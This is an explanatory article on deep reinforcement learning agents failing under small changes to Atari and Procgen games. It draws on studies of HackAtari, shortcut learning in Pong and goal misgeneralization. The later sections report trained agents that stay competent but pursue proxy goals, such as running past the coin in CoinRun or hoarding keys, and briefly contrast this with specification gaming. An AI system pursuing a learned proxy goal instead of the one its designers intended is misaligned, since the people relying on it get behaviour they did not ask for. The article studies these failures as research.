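# Why deep reinforcement learning agents fail under minor changes to goals, objects or layout, and whether auxiliary objectives help

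## What is a deep reinforcement learning agent, and what counts as a minor change?

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error which actions earn the most reward. The program is the agent, and whatever it acts on (a video game, a maze, a robot arm and the table in front of it) is the environment. In deep reinforcement learning, a neural network with many layers picks the actions, often from raw images. By 2020 such agents had passed human scores across the standard collection of Atari games. But an agent that has mastered one version of a game can fail when someone moves the goal, recolours an object or shifts a wall. Telling apart the several possible causes of these failures requires a few definitions.

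### The agent and its network

The usual mathematical description is the Markov decision process, which Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto set out in their textbook chapter *Finite Markov Decision Processes*. At each time step, the agent receives the state of the environment and picks an action. One step later, it receives a numerical reward and a new state. "Markov" means that the state must include everything about the past that affects the future. The process consists of a set of states S, a set of actions A, a transition function P(s′ | s, a) giving the probability of reaching state s′ after action a in state s, a reward function R, and a discount γ between 0 and 1.

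The agent's task is to maximise the return, the discounted sum of rewards:

G = R₁ + γR₂ + γ²R₃ + …

In this description, only the reward function specifies the goal. If a maze gives a reward of +1 at the exit and 0 elsewhere, the task is to reach the exit. The discount favors shorter routes, since without it a 500-step route would score the same as a five-step one.

A policy, π(a | s), gives the probability that the agent takes action a in state s. The value of a state, v(s), is the return the agent can expect from that state if it follows its policy, and q(s, a) is the return it can expect if it first takes action a and then follows its policy. Under the Bellman equation, v(s) = E[r + γv(s′)], the value of a state equals the expected sum of the next reward and the discounted value of the next state.

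A table can hold all the values when there are only a handful of states, but images have too many possible states for a table, so a network has to estimate the values. Echchahed and Castro (2025), in *A Survey of State Representation Learning for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, divide that network into two parts. The encoder, φ, turns an observation o into a list of numbers, the features x = φ(o), which together form the representation. Later layers compute either action probabilities or values from x, and the layers that compute values are called the value head.

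*Investigating the Properties of Neural Network Representations in Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Miahi and colleagues, 2022) gives a small example, an agent that navigates a maze using a 15 by 15 colour image of it. In one version, the encoder has two convolutional layers (filters that scan the image) and a linear layer, and it produces 32 features. The value head has two layers of 64 units. After each move, training shifts the estimate Q(s, a) towards r + γ max Q(s′, a′), the reward just received plus the discounted value of the best next action. This updates both the encoder and the value head. When reward is the only training signal, the encoder is therefore trained to keep information that helps predict values in training, but not to keep anything else.

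An auxiliary objective is a training loss added to the one from reward. It trains the encoder's features for a second task, such as reconstructing the image or predicting the next features. This affects the agent's behaviour indirectly, by changing what the representation contains.

### From one configuration to a family

A single Markov decision process describes one configuration of an environment. To discuss changes, researchers need a family of them. Kirk, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *A Survey of Zero-shot Generalisation in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, use the contextual Markov decision process, in which a context c picks out one member of the family and stays constant throughout an episode. The context may be a random seed that generates a game level, or a list of settings such as wall positions and colours. The agent trains on one set of contexts and faces another set in the test.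 The generalization gap is then

gap(π) = mean return on training configurations − mean return on changed configurations.

In Procgen, a suite of games with computer-generated levels, the standard protocol trains on 200 levels and tests on the full range.

The gap has known weaknesses. An agent that acts at random has a gap of about zero because it is equally bad everywhere, and the gap can also reflect a changed configuration being harder or easier than the original. Kirk and colleagues therefore recommend reporting test return first and the gap second. Definitions of the gap also vary. *Model-Based Transfer Learning for Contextual Reinforcement Learning* (2024) compares one source configuration with one target and takes the absolute difference, so an improvement would also count as a gap.

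Four kinds of change matter here, and each alters a different part of the formalism. Most of the examples in the table come from HackAtari, a set of altered Atari games. Blüml, Tatai and colleagues (2025) built it in *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence* by overwriting the original games' memory while the games run.

| Change | Part of the process it alters | Example |
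|---|---|---|
| Where the goal is | Reward function | The exit of a maze moves to another corner |
| What an object looks like, or is | Observation; for a new shape or type, often transitions or reward as well | The paddle and ball in Breakout turn red |
| Layout | Starting state, and with it the states the agent can reach | Ms. Pac-Man gets a different maze; the shields in Space Invaders shift by one or three pixels |
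| How other objects behave | Transition function | The opponent in Pong stands still while the ball travels towards the agent |

The second row is less clear-cut because a new shape may change the task, while a new colour does not. *World Action Learning via Interaction-Centric Spectral Latent Guidance* (2026), a robotics study, changes only one of object appearance, background, object geometry and initial layout at a time. It leaves out the geometry test for inserting a battery because new dimensions would change the mechanics of the task.

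Researchers have studied some of the four kinds of change more than others. Of the 55 environments that Kirk and colleagues catalogued in 2021, 42 varied the starting state, 29 the observation, 20 the reward and 19 the transitions. None varied only the reward, so none was designed to isolate the effect of a moved goal. Some newer work tests these changes separately, such as *Unsupervised Learning of Efficient Exploration* (2026), which evaluates new goals, new dynamics and new layouts in turn.

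### Testing without training, and testing after it

A zero-shot test puts the trained agent into a changed configuration without further training. Under Kirk and colleagues' definition, an agent with memory may still adjust within an episode but may not carry anything over to the next.

Transfer with relearning instead measures whether features learned for one goal help an agent learn another. Wang and colleagues train an agent on one goal location, freeze its encoder, and train a new value head on a new goal for 100,000 steps. They compare this agent with one that learns the new goal from scratch. The features transfer if they make learning faster, while slower or worse learning is called negative transfer.

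The two tests can rank agents differently. In *Measuring and Characterizing Generalization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Witty, Lee and colleagues (2018) ran both on Amidar, an Atari game in which the player fills in the lines of a grid while avoiding enemies. For the first test, they made small changes, such as moving the player's starting position, and scored the agents with no further training. For the second, they froze the convolutional layers and retrained the rest for 25 million steps against enemies that moved by a new rule. Agents that had explored more during training did clearly better on the first test, but not consistently better on the second. The tests also used different changes, so the mismatch can't be attributed to retraining alone, but it is still a good reason not to substitute one score for the other.

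Some results fall between the two. *Unsupervised Learning of Efficient Exploration* reports returns after 20 adaptation episodes in the new environment. The agent can learn where a goal is during those episodes, so the scores can't be compared directly with zero-shot scores.

### A worked example on a small grid

Sutton and Barto illustrate values with a 5 by 5 grid and a discount of 0.9. This example uses the same grid and discount but simpler rewards. The agent moves north, south, east or west, and a move into the outer wall leaves it in place. Reaching the goal in the top right corner earns a reward of +1 and ends the episode. Every other move earns 0.

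A cell next to the goal has value 1, because the next move collects the reward. One step further out the value is 0 + 0.9 × 1 = 0.9, then 0.81, and in general 0.9^(d−1) at a distance of d moves. The best achievable values are:

| | Column 1 | Column 2 | Column 3 | Column 4 | Column 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Row 5 (top) | 0.73 | 0.81 | 0.90 | 1.00 | goal |
| Row 4 | 0.66 | 0.73 | 0.81 | 0.90 | 1.00 |
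| Row 3 | 0.59 | 0.66 | 0.73 | 0.81 | 0.90 |
| Row 2 | 0.53 | 0.59 | 0.66 | 0.73 | 0.81 |
| Row 1 (bottom) | 0.48 | 0.53 | 0.59 | 0.66 | 0.73 |

Suppose training produces the policy "go east to the last column, then north". This policy is optimal from every cell, and its mean return over the 24 possible starting cells is 0.730.

Now the goal moves to the bottom right corner. The observation shows only the agent's own position, so the agent behaves exactly as before. From the four other cells of the bottom row, it walks east into the new goal by accident. From the remaining 20, it ends up in the top right corner and stays stuck there, because whichever move it makes, the policy in the neighbouring cell sends it straight back. The mean return drops from 0.730 to 0.143, a gap of 0.587. An agent that had learned "north first, then east" would also have scored 0.730 in training, but it would never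 reach the goal after the move. The difference between the two agents comes from how each broke a tie between equally good routes, so it is not evidence about the quality of their features.

A better encoder could not have helped either of them. In the middle cell of the right-hand column, the correct move is north with the old goal and south with the new one, but the observation is identical. No rule that maps the current observation to an action can be right both times. Irpan and Song (2019), in *The Principle of Unchanged Optimality in Reinforcement Learning Generalization*, therefore require that a benchmark have a single policy that is optimal in all training and test configurations. Their example is a simulated robot that observes the positions and velocities of its joints but not the strength of gravity. If gravity changes, the best action changes but the observation does not.

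Memory reduces the problem but doesn't remove it. Suppose the goal is equally likely to be in either right-hand corner, and the agent starts in that same middle cell. Always going north earns 0.9 half the time and nothing otherwise, a mean of 0.45. An agent with memory could check the top corner and, if the goal wasn't there, turn round and reach the other corner on its sixth move for a return of 0.59. Its mean would be about 0.745. An agent that could see the goal would earn 0.9 every time. But an agent trained on one fixed goal never had any reason to learn to search. *Provable Zero-Shot Generalization in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2025) cites a formal version of this limit, a proof that for some families of configurations no zero-shot method can find the best policy for each member. It contrasts this with a result that few-shot methods can.

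The maze used by Wang and colleagues is a hidden-goal case, since its image shows the agent's location but not the goal. A zero-shot failure there would not have been evidence about the representation. Relearning makes sense because the agent can use reward during the second training phase to find the goal's new location.

When the goal is visible, the observation contains the agent's position and the goal's. The rule "match the goal's column, then its row" is optimal for all 25 possible goals, so zero-shot success is possible but not guaranteed. If the goal never moved during training, this rule and the old "east, then north" rule produce the same behaviour and returns, so the reward cannot favour either. The old rule relies on a shortcut, a cue that works in training but is not what the task depends on. *Inferring Behavior-Specific Context Improves Zero-Shot Generalization in Reinforcement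 Learning* (2024) describes earlier experiments in which agents received the context directly as part of their observation, which did not always help.

### Three places where a failure can lie

The grid suggests a way of sorting failures by where the necessary information goes missing.

- **The observation lacks it.** The goal is invisible, so both configurations give the network the same input. Changing the encoder cannot help. Only a different observation, memory or further training can.
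- **The encoder drops it.** The goal is in the image, but the features come out the same wherever it is. Echchahed and Castro describe the general trade-off: a representation with too little information rules out the best policy, and one with too much can slow learning down.
- **The later layers misuse it.** The features do register the goal's position, but the value head learned to ignore it, or learned a response that is right for only one position.

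The first case is easy to check by comparing observations across configurations. Telling the other two apart requires an experiment on the features, such as training a small predictor to read the goal's position from the frozen features. If the predictor succeeds on goal positions it did not train on, the encoder has kept the information and the later layers are more likely to be at fault. Transfer with relearning gives weaker evidence. If a fresh value head learns the new task well on frozen features, those features were rich enough to express the new values, but the head may have learned the goal's location from reward, as in the maze of Wang and colleagues, without the features encoding it.

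Auxiliary objectives act on the encoder, so they are a natural remedy for the second kind of failure. They cannot help with the first, and they can help with the third only indirectly, by making the right features easier for the later layers to use.

### How studies report scores

Atari games count points on very different scales, so researchers convert raw scores before averaging them. The human-normalised score is (A − R) / |H − R|, where A is the agent's score, H is a human's score and R is the score from random play. A result of 0 means the agent did no better than random play, and 1 means it reached human level. If random play earns 100 points, a human 500 and the agent 900, the agent's normalised score is 2.0. The result depends on which human is used for comparison, and Blüml and colleagues use scores from professional game testers.

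For altered games they also report performance change, which is the change in the agent's margin over random play from the original game to the altered one, as a percentage of the original margin. Each margin uses the random score from its own game. If the agent above earns 260 in an altered game where random play earns 60, its margin has shrunk from 800 to 200, a change of −75%. At −100% it does no better than random play. The two measures can give quite different impressions of the same agent, since one that starts at 4.0 can lose half its margin and still have twice the human's.

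*Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice* (Agarwal, Schwarzer and colleagues, 2021) recommends combining results from many games and training runs with the interquartile mean, which discards the lowest and highest quarter of runs and averages the rest. For the eight normalised scores 0, 0, 0.1, 0.2, 0.9, 1.2, 1.5 and 50, the ordinary mean is 6.7, almost entirely because of the last run, while the interquartile mean is 0.6. The paper reports outliers of that size, with two agents getting normalised scores above 50 on the game James Bond. The median also resists outliers, but it would not change if nearly half the games scored zero, and it needs more runs to give a stable answer, in a field where three to ten are typical. The interquartile mean can also hide failures, because a run already in the bottom quarter can collapse completely without changing it. Scores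 for individual games and changes are therefore worth reading alongside it.

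## How much does performance fall when a familiar game is slightly altered?

On altered Atari games, agents often lose more than half their score. Blüml and colleagues trained agents on the original games and then tested them, without further training, on altered versions, most of which should be no harder to play. One agent, IMPALA, lost more than half its score on 10 of 15 games. People who played the altered games generally kept or improved their scores, although they did worse on some.

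Researchers had reported failures of this kind since at least 2017, with fewer agents and fewer games.

### Earlier cases, 2017 and 2018

Kansky and colleagues reported an early example in *Schema Networks* (2017). They trained A3C, a standard deep reinforcement learning agent of the time, on Breakout, in which the player moves a paddle to bounce a ball into a wall of bricks. They then tested it without further training on variants of the game, including one with the paddle slightly higher on the screen and another with an extra wall in the middle. A3C performed badly. The Schema Network, a system that learns rules of cause and effect between objects and plans with them, did much better. But its input was objects already picked out of the image, so the comparison can't separate the benefit of planning from the benefit of a better input. Witty and colleagues cited this work as evidence that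 agents can extrapolate well with an appropriate representation, but added that nobody had yet shown this for deep agents learning from pixels.

Their own 2018 study of Amidar offers a vocabulary for what "slightly altered" means. It sorts the states of a game by how an agent could come across them:

- On-policy states are those the agent meets when it follows its own policy from the usual start.
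- Off-policy states are reachable, but only by playing differently.
- Unreachable states are valid under the rules of the game, but no way of playing leads to them from the usual start.

Good performance in these three groups is called repetition, interpolation and extrapolation, respectively. An ordinary benchmark score measures only repetition, the weakest of the three.

In the study's main example, the researchers created an unreachable state by filling in one line segment of Amidar's grid before play began. This left the agent, a DQN, at least as close to finishing the level, but its reward dropped by an order of magnitude. This may be partly because, in training, the agent always started from the same position and the enemies followed a fixed timetable, so a memorised route could have earned a high score.

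A low score can also mean that a state is simply difficult. Witty and colleagues therefore measured the value estimate error as well:

error(s) = v̂(s) − v(s),

where v̂(s) is the return the network predicts from state s and v(s) is the return the agent goes on to earn. If the network predicts 100 points and the agent collects 10, the error is 90. In a state where nobody could score, an accurate network would predict about zero and the error would be small. A large positive error means that the network's predictions still assume the success it had in training.

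A weakness of these two studies is that the researchers picked the changes themselves. *Generalization and Regularization in DQN* (Farebrother et al., 2018) avoided this by using the modes and difficulty levels that the makers of many Atari games had built in. The study trained DQN agents in a game's default mode and tested them in others. They performed poorly without further training, which the researchers took as a sign that DQN had overspecialised. The researchers also let agents relearn in a new mode, and found that regularisation, meaning training methods that discourage a network from fitting its data too closely, produced features that sped up this learning.

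*Uncovering Surprising Behaviors in Reinforcement Learning via Worst-Case Analysis* (Ruderman et al., 2018) tested agents that had trained on many computer-generated 3D mazes and did about as well as people on average. An automated search adjusted the structure of the mazes to make the agents fail as badly as possible. It found surprisingly simple mazes in which they failed to reach the goal, and the same mazes often defeated agents with quite different networks. The search does little to show how common such mazes are, but it shows that a small average drop in performance can hide complete failures on particular layouts, even after training on many.

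### How HackAtari alters a game

The source code of the Atari games is not public, so researchers can't rewrite the rules directly, and the HackAtari tool edits the games' memory instead. *HackAtari* (Delfosse, Blüml and colleagues, 2024) presented the first version of the tool, with 50 variations of 16 games. The tool builds on earlier work that identified which memory cells hold each object's position, colour or visibility.

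In Freeway, a simple case, the player crosses a road with several lanes of traffic. Cells 77 to 86 hold the colours of the cars, and setting them all to 0 makes every car black. Cells 33 to 43 control the cars' movement, and setting them all to the same number makes the cars travel side by side. The tool can make edits like these at every time step, such as to keep an object from moving, or only at the start of an episode, such as to load a different maze. It can also change the reward.

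Delfosse, Emunds and colleagues (2026) note in *JAXtari* that memory edits mostly disable parts of a game. In Kangaroo, for example, an edit can remove the monkeys that attack the player, but it can't move the ladders, because the game doesn't store their positions in memory. This may be one reason so many of the variations are simplifications.

The main reason, though, is that most earlier robustness tests, as Blüml and colleagues point out, made the task harder, and people also struggle when a task gets harder. An agent that fails at a faster version of Pong may understand the game and just be too slow. If it fails when the game becomes easier, added difficulty can't explain the failure.

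### The 2025 study

The 2025 study tested six agents that learn from pixels. DQN estimates the value of each action, and M-DQN, C51 and i-DQN are variants of it. C51, for example, predicts a distribution of possible returns instead of a single average. PPO and IMPALA train a policy directly, alongside an estimate of value. Each agent trained for 200 million frames, or about 39 days of continuous play at the console's 60 frames per second, so insufficient practice is unlikely to explain the results.

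All six agents did worse on the altered games. Their average human-normalised scores fell by between 0.5 and 1.4, according to Blüml and colleagues' summary. A fall of 1.0 equals the difference between human-level and random play. The study also included four agents with object-based inputs, whose scores fell less on average.

None of the agents was a world model trained to reconstruct its observations and predict future ones. The results therefore apply to agents trained mainly on reward, and don't show whether reconstruction would have helped.

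The appendix lists 32 variations of 17 games, and the comparison with people covers 15 of the games. It separates strict simplifications from changes that leave the difficulty about the same, such as a new maze in Ms. Pac-Man. The study recruited 160 people and kept the data of 128. (The paper is inconsistent here. It also gives figures of 134 participants and 30 variations, but the appendix, which describes the exclusions and lists the variations one by one, supports 128 and 32. Blüml and colleagues have posted only the original version, from May 2025.)

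### Nine changes in detail

The 2024 study is smaller but has a useful control. Delfosse and colleagues tested PPO agents zero-shot and also trained other PPO agents from scratch on each altered game. The scores of these other agents indicate how well the same algorithm can do on an altered game when trained only on that game. Each agent trained for 10 million frames, and the agents' scores are averages over three training runs. The human scores come from at least three people per game, who practised on the original and then played both versions.

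| Game and change | PPO on the original | Same agent, altered game (zero-shot) | PPO trained on the altered game | People, original | People, altered | Random play, altered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boxing: only one arm can punch | 90.9 | 1.9 | 82.2 | 0.6 | −12.8 | −10.8 |
| Donkey Kong: no barrels | 3,480 | 0 | 0 | 7,320 | 50,000 | 0 |
| Freeway: cars at equal speed | 31.4 | 20.4 | 29.1 | 21.7 | 22.4 | 0 |
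| Freeway: all cars one colour | 31.4 | 24.6 | 32.7 | 21.7 | 29.3 | 0 |
| Frostbite: ice floes stand still | 313 | 265 | 991 | 4,916 | 29,360 | 59.4 |
| Kangaroo: no monkeys or coconuts | 1,838 | 0 | 0 | 2,344 | 12,200 | 0 |
| Ms. Pac-Man: different maze | 2,312 | 456 | 2,228 | 4,592 | 6,149 | 135 |
| Pong: opponent freezes | 16.0 | −12.6 | 18.1 | −13.7 | −12.2 | −20.1 |
| Space Invaders: no shields | 724 | 496 | 1,181 | 640 | 726 | 109 |

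Ms. Pac-Man is the clearest case of a layout change. An agent trained in the original maze lost 80% of its score in a new one. A second agent, trained in the new maze, scored about as much there as the first did in the original, so the new maze is no harder to learn. Delfosse and colleagues conclude that the first agent had memorized a pattern of movement rather than learned to navigate.

Some of the smaller drops also look worse against the control, an agent trained on the altered game, because the alteration made the game easier. In Frostbite, the player jumps between ice floes that normally drift sideways. When the floes stood still, the transferred agent's score fell by only 15%, but PPO trained on the altered game reached 991 points, almost four times as many. In Space Invaders, shields normally block missiles from both sides. When they were removed, the transferred agent's score fell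 by 31%, which left it 58% below the score of an agent trained without shields.

Making the cars black in Freeway changes only how the game looks. The cars move as before and every crossing earns the same reward, so the old policy would still work if the agent could apply it. Yet its score fell by 22%, which is a real loss but far from a collapse. The score fell more, by 35%, when the cars kept their colours but all drove at the same speed.

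By 2025, the researchers had added subtler changes, including small shifts in the position of the Space Invaders shields. They had also put more emphasis on the easiest version of Freeway, in which the cars don't move. Blüml and colleagues single out crossing this road as one of the simple tasks at which agents fail.

### The opponent in Pong

The best-known result concerns Pong, a simple form of table tennis in which each player moves a paddle up and down and the first to 21 points wins. In the original game, the computer-controlled opponent constantly follows the ball. In the altered version, "Lazy Enemy", the opponent stops moving after it returns the ball and starts again only when the agent hits the ball back.

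The game stores the height of the opponent's paddle in two memory cells, 21 and 50. To make this change, the tool has to edit cell 21, because the game overwrites any edit to cell 50 at the next step. At each time step, the tool compares the ball's current position with its previous one. If the ball is travelling towards the agent, the tool resets the opponent's paddle to the height at which it last touched the ball.

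None of this affects the ball's flight or the agent's paddle, so the ball is just as easy to return, and a player who watches it can ignore where the opponent stands. Still, the PPO agent went from winning by 16 points to losing by 12.6. Random play loses the altered game by 20.1 points. If it does about as badly in the original, the agent lost nearly 80% of its margin over random play.

Delfosse and colleagues attribute this to a shortcut their group had described in an earlier paper. During training, the opponent's paddle moves with the ball, so its height is a good guide to the ball's height. An agent that lines up with the opponent's paddle can return most shots. As in the grid example, following either cue earns about as much reward, so training does not favour one over the other. When the opponent freezes, its paddle no longer tracks the ball, and the agent misses. In the earlier paper,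 the researchers found the same failure when they hid the opponent entirely.

Watching the agent play the original game would not have revealed the problem, and importance maps, a common diagnostic tool, did not reveal it either. These maps highlight the parts of an image that most affect a network's output. For the Pong agents, they highlighted the ball and both paddles, which seem like the right things for a player to watch. The maps show that the opponent's paddle affects the agent's decision, but not how the network uses it.

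The shortcut explanation is convincing, but these tests don't quite establish it. Freezing the opponent also creates scenes that rarely or never occurred in training, with the ball approaching at one height and the opponent stuck at another. A network might fail on these images even if it hadn't learned to follow the opponent. If the agent does follow the opponent, placing the opponent's paddle higher without changing the ball's path should make the agent move its own paddle too high. If the images are merely unfamiliar, the errors needn't go in any consistent direction.

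The ball remains in full view, so the observation does not cause the failure. We cannot tell from the scores whether the encoder dropped the ball's exact position or the later layers did not use it.

### Is a simpler game also simpler for a network?

The argument from simplifications depends on the assumption that a change that makes a game easier for people should also make it easier for an agent that has learned the task. Kangaroo and Donkey Kong are the hardest cases to reconcile with that assumption. In Kangaroo, the player climbs ladders to rescue a young kangaroo and can earn points along the way by punching monkeys. With the monkeys and falling coconuts removed, people scored five times as much, because nothing stopped them from reaching the top. The PPO agent scored zero, but so did agents trained on the altered game from the start. The altered game is harder to learn than the original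 because the monkeys were a source of early points, and without them an agent exploring at random almost never comes across a reward.

The zero-shot failure still indicates that the original agent had learned to collect points near the start but had never learned to climb, so it had not learned the intended task. In Ms. Pac-Man, by contrast, the agent had a skill that did not carry over to a new maze. An average over many games combines these two kinds of failure.

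Unfamiliar images are a more general difficulty. These agents receive the four most recent frames, shrunk to 84 by 84 pixels, and train only on frames that occur while they play. A road full of motionless cars is trivial for a person, but it is unlike any input the network has trained on, because the cars moved in every earlier set of four frames. Nothing in the training loss makes simpler scenes easier for the network to handle. Failure on an easier game is therefore good evidence that the agent's skill depends on details of the training images, but weaker evidence about which details matter or whether the agent uses one specific shortcut.

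People also bring prior knowledge to these games. Gershman and co-authors recorded how people learn several Atari games and found that they play well within minutes, whereas the best agents of the time needed hundreds of hours. People already know from outside Freeway that parked cars won't hit anyone. The comparison with people therefore shows that someone who knows the original game can play the altered one, but not that a better learning algorithm could do the same after learning only from the same frames.

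Some of the 2024 human scores also call for caution. People's scores in Freeway rose from 21.7 to 29.3 when all the cars became one colour, although this doesn't make the road easier to cross. With so few players, the rise could be due to chance, or to practice, since everyone had trained on the original first. Either could also explain part of the gains elsewhere. In one-armed Boxing, people got worse, scoring slightly below random play on average. Losing an arm is a handicap, so this variation doesn't belong with the simplifications.

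People's scores were also more stable than the agent's without always being higher. In the altered Pong, people lost by 12.2 points and the PPO agent by 12.6, but the agent had done better in the original game, while people had been just as bad at it. In Freeway with black cars, the agent still scored more after its drop than people had in the unaltered game. The human results support the claim that people's skill, whatever its level, depended much less on details that don't matter to the task.

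The strongest evidence for a failure of transfer comes from comparing agents trained on the altered game with agents trained only on the original, which requires no assumptions about what people find easy. In seven of the nine variations, PPO trained on the altered game came close to, matched or exceeded its score on the original. In those seven, neither the difficulty of the altered game nor the capacity of the network can explain the zero-shot result.

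### Newer results on rebuilt games

The same research group has since rebuilt 45 Atari games so that researchers can change the rules in the code. In October 2026, Delfosse, Emunds and colleagues reported zero-shot tests on 15 of them. They trained PPO on the unmodified games for 10 million steps, with three runs per game, then tested the agents on a wider range of changes than memory edits allow. Most scores fell. On several games, they fell even when the change only simplified the task or replaced the images of objects without changing the gameplay.

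The results from the rebuilt games make it less likely that the earlier failures were a side effect of overwriting memory in a running program. Several of the same researchers ran both studies, so the second is not an independent replication. The new tests used only PPO, so they don't show whether newer kinds of agents do better.

Delfosse and colleagues designed their rebuilt games to behave like the originals, and agents learn both at a similar pace and find the same shortcuts in games such as Kangaroo and Bank Heist. Even so, the researchers write that policies don't transfer directly between separately built versions of a game, because small differences in timing or in the random number generator are enough to prevent it. They give this as a reason for their design choices and report no measurements, but if they are right, an agent can fail on a copy that most players would take for the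 same game.

The researchers are also more careful than those behind the earlier papers about what counts as a fair test. Some of the available modifications change the goal or the difficulty. One for Asteroids penalises the player for shooting, and one for Bank Heist takes away 500 points for destroying a police car. An agent trained under the old rules can't see that the reward has changed, so its lower score is another example of the hidden-goal problem. A smaller paddle in Breakout makes the game harder for any player. The researchers recommend reporting results separately for changes to appearance, dynamics and reward, and for easier and harder variants.

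## What do agents pursue when the goal moves or its object changes?

An agent can score low in a changed game because it has lost its skill and gets stuck or dies early, or because it plays as well as before but heads for something that no longer earns reward. Both can happen in CoinRun, a platform game in the Procgen suite. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues give a change in the image's contrast as an example of what can cause the loss of skill. When they instead moved the coin that had earned the reward in training, the agent still jumped over obstacles and avoided enemies, but it ran past the coin to the end of the level.

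Researchers call it goal misgeneralization when an agent stays competent in a changed environment but pursues something other than the intended goal. Koch, Langosco and colleagues (2021) first reported the experiments in *Objective Robustness in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, where they called the behaviour an objective robustness failure. The 2022 version of the paper uses the current term, taken from Rohin Shah, and adds a formal definition.

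*Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah et al., 2022) stresses that an agent can learn an unintended goal even when the reward is correct. Goal misgeneralization therefore differs from specification gaming, in which the designers reward the wrong thing and the agent scores well by doing it. CoinRun's designers wanted the agent to get the coin and rewarded it for that, so an agent that runs past the coin scores badly on the reward it trained on.

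### What counts as pursuing a goal

Suppose an agent trained on a reward function R earns little reward in a changed environment because it acts capably but appears to optimise a different function, R′. Informally, its goal has misgeneralized, and R′ is its behavioural objective. An agent has a behavioural objective if describing it as pursuing that objective helps to predict what it does. This does not imply anything about what the network stores.

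The formal definition turns "helps to predict" into a comparison of probabilities. Let τ be a trajectory, the sequence of states and actions in an episode. Two mixtures each give it a probability:

p_agt(τ) = Σ η(R) p(τ | R), summed over possible goals R

p_dev(τ) = Σ η(d) p(τ | d), summed over possible devices d

An "agent" picks actions that lead to a goal R, with some random moves. A "device" follows a fixed table that lists an action for each observation, and has no goal. The weights η are the prior plausibility of each goal or device. A policy shows goal misgeneralization if it earns low reward in the test and, on average over its test trajectories, p_agt(τ) is greater than p_dev(τ).

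A test of this method on a 20 by 20 grid used scripted trajectories instead of a trained network. One script took the shortest path to the goal's old location after the goal had moved. The calculated probability that an agent produced this trajectory was 0.9999, the same as for a script that went to the new location. For a script that wandered at random until it hit a memorised path, the probability was only 0.07. Comparing the mixtures therefore distinguishes competent from incompetent behaviour, and the reward then shows whether competent behaviour was directed at the right goal.

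The answer depends on which goals and devices the researchers allow. On the grid, every accessible square was a possible goal with equal weight, and a device's only input was the type of cell in front of it. CoinRun has no such obvious list. "Always move right" is a simple goal there but also close to a simple device, so the choice of weights could decide the answer. Langosco and colleagues accept that useful weights are hard to define and that the calculation quickly becomes intractable in large environments. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) points out that the definition also lacks a formal criterion for low reward. For their trained agents, the researchers simply watched whether the agent reliably went somewhere other than the intended goal.

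### Four experiments

All four experiments use games adapted from Procgen. Unless otherwise stated, the agents learned from pixels with PPO on 100,000 computer-generated levels for 200 million steps. Every test was zero-shot.

| Game | In training | In the test | What the agent did |
|---|---|---|---|
| CoinRun | The coin is always at the far right of the level | The coin is at a random place within reach | Ran to the end of the level, often missing the coin |
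| Maze with cheese | The cheese is always in the top right corner | The cheese is at a random place | Went to the top right corner |
| Maze with a gem | A yellow gem is at a random place | The maze holds a yellow star and a red gem | Almost always went to the yellow star, though it occasionally got stuck |
| Keys and chests | There are twice as many chests as keys, and each opened chest earns a reward | There are twice as many keys as chests | Collected all the keys before opening the last chest |

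In CoinRun and the cheese maze, the agent can see the goal, unlike in the hidden-goal grid discussed earlier, so missing information in the observation does not explain its failures.

The CoinRun agent may have learned to go to the end of the level, or simply to keep moving right. Koch and colleagues tested this by making the wall at the end of the level permeable. The agent reached the wall in 114 episodes and continued through it every time. But the network's value estimate typically peaked just before the wall, where the coin usually lies in training. On a set of 950 images, a visible coin made no discernible difference to the estimate. The policy and the value estimate were trained on the same reward and shared convolutional layers, yet they depended on different things, and neither depended much on the coin. Describing the agent as having a single goal is therefore a simplification,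 even in this simple case.

In keys and chests, unlike the other games, the substitute goal never earned any reward by itself. Keys were scarce in training and each one could open a chest, so an agent that focused on finding keys did well. In the test, half the keys were useless, but the agent still went out of its way to collect them. Sometimes it spent the rest of the episode trying to reach the keys in its inventory, displayed in a corner of the screen. Koch and colleagues suggest that keys were easier to learn to pursue because the agent came across them more often than it earned a reward. They describe the agent as a key collector, which is plausible, but "collect every key, then open the chests" fits most of the same behaviour.

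### What a few random coins change

Koch and colleagues also trained CoinRun agents with the coin in a random place 0, 2, 3, 6 or 11% of the time, then tested them with the coin always in a random place. The more often the coin was placed randomly in training, the less often the agents ran past it to the end of the level. Much of the improvement came by 2%, where this failure was roughly a third as common as at 0%. However, the agents also died or got stuck more often, so avoiding this failure did not always mean collecting the coin.

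It wasn't obvious beforehand that so few examples would help this much. Countless rules fit a training set in which 2% of coins are out of place, including "go right, except in levels that look like these", and most of them would fail on new levels. The agents often went for the coin anyway, which suggests that the network and training method make some rules much more likely to be learned than others, and that coin-seeking is among the easier ones to learn once moving right is no longer quite enough.

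### Colour, shape and the identity of an object

In the gem maze, neither choice is a mistake in itself, because the agent had earned its reward by reaching an object that was both yellow and gem-shaped, and the reward did not distinguish between the two properties. Koch and colleagues attribute the agents' preference for yellow to inductive bias, the tendency of a network and its training method to learn some rules more readily than others.

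Ramanauskas and Şimşek (2023), in *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning*, looked for a more specific cause by training over 1,000 agents and testing them on more than 10 million episodes. Working from the original code, they describe the objects a little differently, with a yellow line in training, then a red line and a yellow gem in the test. They found a flaw in how the game shrinks each image to 64 by 64 pixels before the agent receives it, which made lines disappear about half the time but gems only about a fifth of the time.

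They therefore redrew the objects in pure colours and used small mazes without dead ends. These changes also cut the training time per agent from 40 hours to 40 minutes on a graphics processor, so they could train 100 agents that differed only in their random seed, which sets the network's initial weights and the training levels. Each agent then played 1,000 new levels. To check that the agents were still competent, the researchers measured how long they took to reach an object. Trained agents took about 4 steps, compared with 96 for random moves.

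Most agents still chose the yellow gem over the red line. But when the researchers replaced the red line with a green one, many agents chose the line. The explanation lies in how a computer encodes colour. An image reaches the network as three grids of numbers, for red, green and blue, and yellow is red plus green. On a black background, the objects appear as follows:

| Object | Red channel | Green channel |
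|---|---|---|
| Yellow line (the goal in training) | Visible | Visible |
| Yellow gem | Visible | Visible |
| Red line | Visible | Invisible |
| Green line | Invisible | Visible |

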